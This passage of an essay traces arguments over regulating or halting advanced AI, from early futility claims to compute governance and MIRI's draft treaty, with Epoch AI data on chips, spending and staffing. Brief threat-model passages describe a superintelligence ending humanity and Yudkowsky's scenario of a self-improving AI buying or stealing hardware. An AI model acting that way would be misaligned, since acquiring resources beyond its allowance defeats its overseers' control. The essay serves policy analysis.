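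The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed the point about chip factories in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012). He argued that brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, needs enormous computing power and therefore depends on cheap processors from ever more advanced factories. These factories are expensive and vulnerable to states, though not to terrorists, so he concluded that regulating them globally could delay emulation. Yudkowsky had noticed in 2000 that each new factory cost more than the last, but he did not draw this conclusion. The argument is stronger when applied to emulation than to AI in general, because an emulation has to reproduce a brain, whereas a cleverly designed AI might need much less computing power. Regulation would also require agreement from the states that host the factories and some way to stop another state from building its own.

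*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) discusses whether AI could be slowed down, but does not mention chip factories. Luke Muehlhauser, the director of the Singularity Institute, wanted faster research on safety and slower research on AI's abilities. Hibbard answered that any effort to slow AI was wasted because businesses, armies, investors and doctors all had strong reasons to speed it up. Muehlhauser thought slowing it would be very difficult but possible. He suggested persuading a few leading researchers to stop, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project, or getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he admitted that the second approach might start an arms race.

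Hibbard still thought the political problem was harder than the technical one. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first issued in 2014, he imagined a company that supplies everyone with an electronic companion, connects them all to one central AI and tells it to maximise profits. He described his political instincts as "somewhat libertarian", but warned that a libertarian approach would lead AI systems to compete with each other, which might make safety rules hard to enforce. The 2015 edition gives one of his affiliations as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of the organisation he had criticised in 2003.

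Most other proposals were less specific than his. In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested that universities set up boards to review AGI research, like those that oversee medical and social research, according to LessWrong. Such boards would not cover companies or armies. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the field in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and sorted the proposals into actions for society, external constraints on an AI, and ways to design an AI to be safe. The proposals for society ranged from doing nothing to relinquishment, with the regulation of research in between.

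Wealthy people also began to call for oversight. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps at the national and international level. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes him as expecting governments that took the matter seriously to "out-resource any private company". Later that year, Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.

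The lawyer Matthew Scherer gave the fullest legal treatment in 2015. He explained that a regulator might not see AI research at all because it needs little visible infrastructure, the people working on one project may be scattered across several countries, and they can build its parts separately without knowing what the others intend. Even someone with the finished product may be unable to tell how it works. Scherer nevertheless proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while makers of uncertified systems could still sell them but would be strictly liable.

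Scherer's scheme makes secrecy expensive for anyone who wants to sell a product, without requiring officials to find every laboratory. It has much less influence over a state or group that never intends to sell anything.

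## The later case for control through chips, and who changed sides

Compute governance can reach the secret laboratories and foreign armies that Scherer's liability rules would miss, because even someone who never intends to sell an AI needs chips to train it. Hibbard worked out much of the idea in 2003, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was its first full statement. Its 19 authors included OpenAI employees, academics and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

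### What makes chips easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues divided the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Compute depends on chips, which have to be made in a factory, whereas anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model. Joy had worried about ideas for the same reason.

They argued that four features make chips a good point of control. Large-scale training is easy to detect because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Suppliers can withhold chips, which is impossible with an algorithm once it has been published. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform, so a law can set a numerical threshold instead of defining AGI. A few companies dominate the main steps of production, so a government has few suppliers to watch.

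If this is right, most of the old argument that regulation is futile fails, at least while advanced AI needs a lot of computing power. The argument that regulation is harmful also weakens. Kurzweil and More expected a ban to bind responsible researchers and miss reckless ones, but reckless developers have to buy chips from the same suppliers. Officials could also act before a dangerous program existed for people to copy, and they would not have to judge whether its goals were safe.

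Sastry and colleagues described several ways to use this control. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips, or require cloud companies to report large training runs. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make it hard to combine thousands of them for one large run. Risky runs could also require the consent of several parties before they start.

They did not call for a halt, and they disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable. They wanted regulators to leave small-scale computing alone. They warned that better algorithms would weaken the controls, and that some specialised systems, such as military ones, might be dangerous despite using little compute. They also admitted that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive method behind current AI, biased them towards finding compute important. Compute governance would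 not have stopped Yudkowsky from building the efficient, well-designed mind he envisioned in 2008.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what a government would need to go further. Locating chips comes first, because authorities have to find hardware before they can inspect it or shut it down.

### Yudkowsky asks for a worldwide halt

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the graphics chips on which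 companies train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if that country had nuclear weapons and might retaliate.

The cap would fall over the years to make up for more efficient algorithms. This partly answers his own point about supercomputers and laptops, but a cap that keeps falling will eventually apply to ordinary computers.

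In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to find other options and that he did not expect governments to adopt this one. He was still as doubtful about collective decisions as he had been in his reply to Joy, but he no longer saw an alternative.

He also wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, but that an alliance of nuclear powers could enforce a ban on a country that refused. Using force would avoid his old objection to unanimous strategies because fewer governments would have to agree, but it would risk war with any that did not.

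### Why MIRI turned to policy

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, followed him in January 2024, when it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, and that its policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI also said that its founders had originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. MIRI dates its resulting change of focus to about 2003, although he had published a book-length study of Friendly AI in 2001.

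In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI still put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because an agreement would so obviously be hard to enforce. It later gave two reasons for putting more hope in an agreement. It had lost hope that anyone would learn in time how to align AI, that is, give it goals compatible with human survival. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking those present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

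MIRI thought its policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop AI development later.

One MIRI staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better suited to research, particularly on safety standards that regulators could use, and expected little from regulation in the next one to three years. A reader raised a more basic objection, that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment and their lack of success proved little about the problem. This is a fair criticism of MIRI's confidence, but somebody who thinks the problem only might take decades also has a reason to want more time. MIRI's position became firmer, and by the end of the year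 MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

### The draft agreement

Twenty years after Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name a specific rule, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) still found few concrete proposals for an international regime, and offered a draft. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the book's website carried *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November, MIRI's technical governance team issued a revised version that gave less power to a central authority and more to the intelligence services of the United States and China.

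The revised version appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its rules depend on the total number of operations in a training run and the size of a group of chips, measured against Nvidia's H100.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
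| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Only with approval, under monitoring, and with methods on an approved list |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Illegal |
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Illegal |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

The limits are strict enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-R1 again, though people could go on using it. Training that Chinese model took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which was Hibbard's limit for an entire machine.

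The cluster limit prevents the largest runs much better than the smaller ones. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only 73 days to reach the limit for further training of an existing model and a week to pass the threshold for monitoring. No inspector would be present if an owner broke these lower limits at home, so the agreement has to catch such violations by other means.

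Scher and colleagues' plan includes finding the world's existing chips. They argued that tracking only new ones would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. To find them, they proposed combining sales records, power consumption data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, because methods for checking them remotely are immature and an owner could decline to install the necessary software.

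The agreement also restricts research, which Sastry and colleagues had not proposed. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which nobody has to report, would match what 10<sup>24</sup> achieves today in a little over four years. The agreement would therefore ban or control work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training over many sites. Scher and colleagues called such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but thought them unavoidable. They estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview.

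They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between just those two countries might gain a couple of years. The agreement therefore denies advanced chips to countries that stay outside, and its members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack a facility where somebody was building superintelligence.

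The rules had changed little by 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same thresholds and describes a gradual route to them. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking chips within their own borders. They would then warn each other of major training runs and jointly test inspection methods before agreeing to binding limits. Abecassis has since compared the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies sometimes form against a shared threat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement in conference proceedings in July, and still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

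### What changed and what did not

| Question | Yudkowsky, 2000 to 2008 | Yudkowsky and MIRI, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can governments control computing power? | Perhaps a few very expensive machines, but not computers in general | Yes, for now, because few companies can make AI chips |
| Can a careful team build a safe AI first? | It has a fair chance | No, not with present methods |
| Can one violator decide everything? | Yes | Yes |
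| Can officials tell whether an AI is safe? | No | No, and neither can anyone else |
| Would a ban that binds only the careful help? | No | Hardly |

The most important change concerns the plan for a private team to build friendly AI. By 2024, according to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that people of present intelligence should not attempt to align a superintelligence. They wanted science to make humans smarter first, and those humans to take on the problem. Others have come to doubt the plan for a different reason. A contribution to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that such a project would almost certainly put its key people in a position to seize power over the world. Hibbard had raised a similar question in 2006.

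In *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a few manufacturers make the chips suitable for advanced AI and that a single Dutch company, ASML, sells some of the key technology. MIRI's case for controlling hardware now depends on the point about chip factories that Gwern made in 2012.

Yudkowsky's opinion of politicians has also improved slightly. In an essay from the spring of 2026, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he described telling the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres that an AI in another country could kill people just as easily. The sponsors later added a restriction on chip exports. He wrote that politicians were sometimes much more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe.

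But he and MIRI still do not support ordinary regulation through licences and safety tests. Scher and colleagues rejected licensing because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". This is Yudkowsky's old objection to review boards, but he used to think the best researchers knew better than the board. He now thinks nobody knows enough, so the objection supports stopping everyone. MIRI has in effect moved from opposing both relinquishment and regulation to supporting a long but temporary relinquishment. Its version is narrower than Joy's, since it allows medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses.

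A halt also postpones the problem of official judgement without solving it, because somebody must eventually decide that it is safe to resume. MIRI conceded that regulators may have trouble telling when it is. Scher and colleagues suggested waiting until alignment research had years of proven success and a consensus that its methods work. Governments would still have to judge whether the consensus was real, probably under pressure from companies that wanted to resume.

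Scher and colleagues still expected a rapid jump, but over months or a few years instead of days or hours, as AI automated AI research and became far superhuman. That might leave time for an emergency law, but they did not want to rely on it, because nobody can predict at what scale of training an AI becomes dangerous. They still held that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be the end of humanity. Yudkowsky once saw this as a reason to think regulation was hopeless, and it is now used to justify the inspections and the threat of force.

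### The continuing sceptics

Some critics accept that chips are scarce but doubt that they resemble uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors who guard the fuel do not have to monitor how the electricity is used. AI chips can do almost any kind of computing, so inspectors have to know how their owners use them. Sastry and colleagues themselves listed threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. Their advice to exclude small-scale computing would reduce those risks, but MIRI's limit is low enough to affect a well-funded university laboratory.

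Yudkowsky responded to the charge of tyranny by arguing that the world had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without becoming tyrannical. He said a ban on smuggling chips and building a superintelligence would add very little to what almost everyone is already forbidden to do. He also distinguished the force behind a law, which people can predict and avoid, from ordinary violence. One reader replied that states can be capricious too, and that being official does not make their force predictable.

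The nuclear precedent supports a weaker claim than MIRI needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that a single superintelligence would be comparable to a full-scale nuclear war.

Scher and colleagues also argued that the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than their agreement does, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might put one to ten people in control of the world. The argument is good if one thinks companies may succeed at alignment, but it is weak for MIRI, which thinks they will almost certainly fail, in which case nobody would be in control.

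Other sceptics think governments will never be frightened enough to sign. Neither superpower expected to win a nuclear war, but many leaders think a country could win a race to superintelligence. Inspections don't give a government a reason to stop if it expects to win. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after a near-disaster.

Both sides face the problem of how long chip controls could last. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small to police. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, another page on their book's website, where they say that AI will not need enormous computing power forever and that people could learn from existing models how to build more efficient ones. If the restrictions on research failed and algorithms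 kept improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after ten years a single H100 could do in about five hours what now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Progress would probably be slower without big clusters to test ideas on. But MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and a halt that long would depend more on controlling what researchers learn than on counting chips.

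## How much computing power and how many people advanced AI takes

Chip controls can stop an AI project only if the project needs a lot of chips. Yudkowsky imagined a hacker in a basement and McGinnis a researcher in a garage, neither of whom would need many. Much of the case that regulation is futile rests on people like them being able to build AGI first. So far, this argument has badly underestimated the hardware that advanced AI takes. It has also underestimated the number of people, but by less.

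### The hardware they expected

Joy had forecast that a computer a million times as powerful as a desktop machine of 2000 would be enough for human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky put a desktop chip at about a billion operations per second, so Joy's computer would perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup>. Hibbard chose the same number for his legal limit, though he worried that Goertzel's program might need only 10<sup>11</sup>, the power of about a hundred desktop machines. Yudkowsky declined to say how much computing power was needed because he thought it depended on how clever the builders were.

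The hardware Joy predicted arrived earlier than he expected. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and cost about $31,000 in 2025. If speed were all that mattered, a graduate student with a bank loan could buy a machine fast enough for a human-level mind.

But these estimates concern how fast a computer must be to run a mind that somebody has already designed, and nobody has designed one by hand. Developers instead train a model by starting with a network of random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the network performs well. Training a frontier model takes more operations than one chip could complete in thousands of years. Yudkowsky had considered building AI by brute force, but only as something reckless people might do.

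### Hanson's doubts about small projects

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted the small-team scenario for reasons that had little to do with computing power. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts on the question from late 2008. Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists being pitched by a company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and come out only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade them that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

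The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team with that aim, and in 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that effective tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

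Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed for lack of what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. A better text editor makes a programmer slightly faster but no smarter, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described two extreme forms of AI takeoff. In a local takeoff, the few leading projects keep their research secret, and their designs differ too much for them to trade improvements. The winning AI spreads easily onto more hardware and turns a seven-day lead into a decisive one. In a global takeoff, many projects with similar designs buy, sell and copy each other's improvements, so nobody gets far ahead. He compared a global takeoff to China, whose economy was growing faster than Australia's because it could import existing knowledge, and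 a local one to early humans and chimpanzees, who could not share genes. He still expected a local takeoff, but he had moved some way towards Hanson's view because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their methods.

The evidence now partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The leading developers are few and secretive, and their models run on as much hardware as they can pay for, as in Yudkowsky's local case. But nearly all of these developers use versions of one design, the transformer, and their leads are short. Two rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, made the top two models on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. As Hanson predicted, no small project has leapt ahead of the world.

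The disagreement about self-improvement is still open, because it concerns what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky's single winner also doesn't have to be small. A company with a million chips could leap ahead of the rest, so the failure of the garage theory is only weak evidence against his first-mover effect.

### What a frontier model takes

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the industry. According to its *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Epoch AI's highest estimate is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Newer models may well have taken more, but companies seldom publish the figure.

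Chips did get cheaper, as expected. Since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more computing every year. But developers enlarged their training runs much faster, by fivefold a year. Dividing five by 1.49 implies that training costs rise about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold. The argument from cheap hardware left out this growth in training runs. Laptops do eventually match old supercomputers, but by then frontier developers are using far larger systems.

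Finishing a training run of Grok 4's size in 100 days would take about 58,000 H100s working at full speed, which no real run achieves. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost $1.8 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The owner can reuse the chips, so this is an upfront cost rather than the cost of one model. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 2,300 chips and $72 million.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the work. Most of the research compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of having "algorithmically got the right thing" before paying for a long run. A small team that raised the money for one large run would still not know which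 run to do. Developers who are behind can learn some of this from the leaders, though Epoch AI found mixed evidence on how much it saves them.

| Developer | AI compute in use, December 2025 (in H100s) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
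| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These are Epoch AI's estimates, and they include compute used to serve customers as well as compute used for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. The ranges overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which company had the most, but even the low end of the lowest range is more than half a million chips.

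The spending has grown just as fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In 2008 Yudkowsky used raising a hundred million dollars as his example of something hard that a determined group could still do. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about a day. A hundred million dollars would buy about 3,200 H100 chips. At full speed, they could repeat GPT-4's training in ten weeks, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take them five years.

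Anthropic told investors much the same when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It wrote in its prospectus that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Forlini put the company's compute commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion and expected the company to need more.

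Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counted more broadly and expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year, almost one per cent of world economic output.

### How many people

The number of people needed is much less daunting. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic earned about $14 million a year per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million. Anthropic's annualized revenue that spring was between $30 billion and $45 billion, which implies two or three thousand employees. An anonymous web page, *Anthropic hits $30B revenue with 5,000 staff*, gives 3,000 to 5,000 employees for Anthropic and 4,500 for OpenAI. None of these figures is solid, but they all suggest a few thousand employees per company.

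That is far more than the team of twenty programmers James Miller imagined, but it is small for a project this important. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. McCarthy's figure of 0.3 Manhattan Projects was much too high if he meant staff.

Part of the explanation is that these companies spend most of their money on computing power. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, compute made up between 57 and 70 per cent of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers in 2025. The payroll also leaves out the people who design the chips, build the data centres or wrote the decades of published research that the companies started from. Hanson's large community still exists, but most of its members work outside these companies.

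Small teams have also had some of the most important ideas. In 2012 two graduate students and their supervisor at the University of Toronto used two video-game graphics cards to train the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. Google bought their company the following year. Hibbard had predicted very nearly this in 2003, when he wrote that individual researchers would have the breakthroughs and wealthy organisations would acquire them. OpenAI and Anthropic also began small, and reached the frontier by raising enough money to grow. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

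### Who owns the chips and who makes them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a few other cloud companies. Yudkowsky had planned to rent his supercomputers too, and hoped for vendors who would turn a blind eye. Today's vendors have their own AI products to run, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported. Anthropic has started leasing its own data centres, partly to rely less on cloud vendors.

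Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. The world had bought the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by then, so the other 29 per cent was equivalent to nearly six million, about a hundred times what a 100-day training run of Grok 4's size needs. The five leading developers together used less than half of the world total, so a government that watched only them would miss most of the world's AI chips. The rest of the compute went to uses such as recommending videos, running smaller companies' models and research in biology.

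Chips cost too much for small teams to train the largest models, but not for a large country such as China. One of China's largest data centres is Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI, it has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By the same arithmetic, Horinger could still finish a training run of Grok 4's size in about two months.

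Ownership is even more concentrated earlier in the supply chain. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Making the best chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells those machines. The chips also need stacks of fast memory, which make up 63 per cent of their component costs, according to Epoch AI. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this memory.

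After another quarter of a century of the rising factory costs that Yudkowsky noticed in 2000, very few companies can afford to build one.

### Hibbard's number and the Earth Simulator

A single H100 now reaches the 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second that Hibbard set as the limit for a whole learning machine. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 million times his limit. His limit for chips on public sale was a thousandth of an H100's speed, so a regulator still using his numbers would have to issue certificates for every AI chip in existence.

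Hibbard's limit was also far stricter than he intended, since he wanted to stop only machines far above the human level. A machine running just below the limit would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4. Even MIRI's proposed halt sets its limit for unmonitored clusters 16 times higher than his.

His choice of what to control has held up much better. Chip factories are still scarce, and he was right about what kind of owner and building the most powerful AIs would have. Only his price of $5 billion was too low, since a one-gigawatt AI data centre now costs $38 billion up front. A law can keep the same control point and revise the number, but this is difficult because the number may have to rise to catch only the largest projects and also fall if better algorithms make smaller projects dangerous.

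Computers at the time were far too slow to train modern AI models. Japan's Earth Simulator, the supercomputer in the picture that Hibbard linked to, ran at about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would have taken the Earth Simulator 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 16,000 years. A run of Grok 4's size would have taken about 400,000 years. The comparison is rough because the Earth Simulator did more precise arithmetic than AI training needs, but no adjustment for precision would reduce the training time to a human lifetime.

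So nobody could have built GPT-4 in 2003 with the method OpenAI later used, even with complete instructions and the best computer on Earth. Yudkowsky's target date for a seed AI was then seven years away. He might reply that he never meant to use that method, and the calculation doesn't rule out a better one. But it does show that the only method known to work was out of everyone's reach in 2003, and that the first people able to use it needed a great deal of money.

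### Building without understanding

Yudkowsky also claimed that enough computing power lets people create an AI they do not understand, and this claim has held up much better. In 2013 he supported it by arguing from evolution that a large enough search can take the place of insight. Natural selection has no foresight and no model of the world, yet it produced human intelligence by trying, on his naive estimate, 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> organisms.

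Training a neural network is much more efficient than natural selection, but it has the same feature. Developers choose the design, the data and a way of scoring the results, and training then sets billions of numbers that no person chose. Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Developers use the experiments that Douglas described to discover which recipes work, often without a theory that would have predicted the results.

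Building advanced AI still takes skill as well as scale, however. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, and according to Transformer, assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' better algorithms. That kind of skill makes a model more capable, but Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that making an AI safe takes a different kind of understanding, which faster computers do not supply, and nothing in the record of training runs contradicts him.

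He was wrong about who would build AI. In his model, as compute grows, people need less and less ability to build AI, until someone careless manages it. But the cost of the compute needed to develop frontier models for the first time rose so quickly that only a handful of companies could take part, and they hired many of the ablest researchers in the field. Experts are building AI that they do not fully understand.

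### Whether a small team could be enough again

A better method could change this, and there is some reason to think one is possible. Suppose Joy was right that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are enough for a human-level mind. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person of thirty has used about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to learn everything they know. That is one five-hundredth of the operations used to train Grok 4. A thousand H100s, costing about $31 million, could perform that many in twelve days. But the brain began with a design that evolution needed all those organisms to find, and a programmer would have to find a substitute.

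Known methods are also improving quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After about nine years at that rate, the Earth Simulator could train a model as capable as GPT-4 in a single year. This mostly helps people copy what somebody else has already built. To build something first, a small team has to beat rivals who can use the same improvements. Colossus 2 could carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about eleven minutes, so a large company can try a hundred ideas in the time a small team needs for one. The small team would have to think of something its rivals had missed and keep it secret until the work was finished. The Toronto group found such an idea in 2012 but published its results.

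The largest training runs may also stop growing so fast. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading developers could be using most of the world's AI chips within a few years, and that their compute could not then keep growing at the present rate unless AI transformed the economy. If the largest runs stopped growing altogether, cheaper chips would slowly let others catch up. If computing power per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year, the chips for a run of Grok 4's size would fall in cost from $1.8 billion to $1 million in about nineteen years. Better algorithms would shorten that considerably. Yudkowsky's laptop argument would then begin to apply again, though slowly enough to leave time for legislation.

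Yudkowsky also described a scenario in 2013 in which the first AI to sustain its own improvement buys or steals access to far more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. A small team would need only enough compute to start the process, but the AI would have to be good at AI research while still running on the team's own machines. He admitted that a weaker AI might make no progress at any affordable scale, in which case human researchers would have to do the work until it could match them at computer science. The record so far looks more like this second case, since AI systems became seriously useful to AI researchers only after companies had trained them at enormous expense.

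Coding agents are now very useful. The value of those used by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and noted its claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is close to Hanson's UberTool, except that Anthropic sells its tools along the way. Anthropic also discusses return on investment throughout its 318-page prospectus. In 2008 Yudkowsky said such talk from an UberTool would make him suspicious, because its founders would not be acting as if they believed in the idea.

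If AI takes over most of the research, advanced AI will still take few people, as the old premise held, but it will no longer take little computing power. AI researchers run on chips, so whoever has the most chips will also have the most researchers. Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A company might then need only twenty people, but it would also need a data centre. A government could still find the data centre, but it would have a harder time finding an informer. Hibbard expected large illegal projects to leak through quarrels among their many experts, and a company this small would have hardly any experts.

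## Whether AI spreads out of reach once it exists

Inspectors can find a data centre, but the model it produces is a file, which people can copy as easily as the ideas that worried Joy. If one release makes a model permanently available to everyone, a government that controls chips can decide little beyond who gets the model first and how long they have it before everyone else.

### Inventing, reproducing and copying

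The early writers often treated inventing, reproducing and copying an AI capability as one task. Inventing it takes many experiments as well as the final training run. Reproducing it is easier, because the second group knows that it can be done and roughly how. Copying it takes only the finished weights. Yudkowsky's lone hacker and McGinnis's researcher in a garage were supposed to invent advanced AI. But Yudkowsky's remark that yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop is about reproducing it, since by the time the laptop arrives somebody has already used the supercomputer to build it.

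AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was much easier to reproduce. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small team of academics came fairly close to matching it within seven months, working from limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that worked through a problem at length before answering, several rivals also had their own versions within months, some trained with several times less compute.

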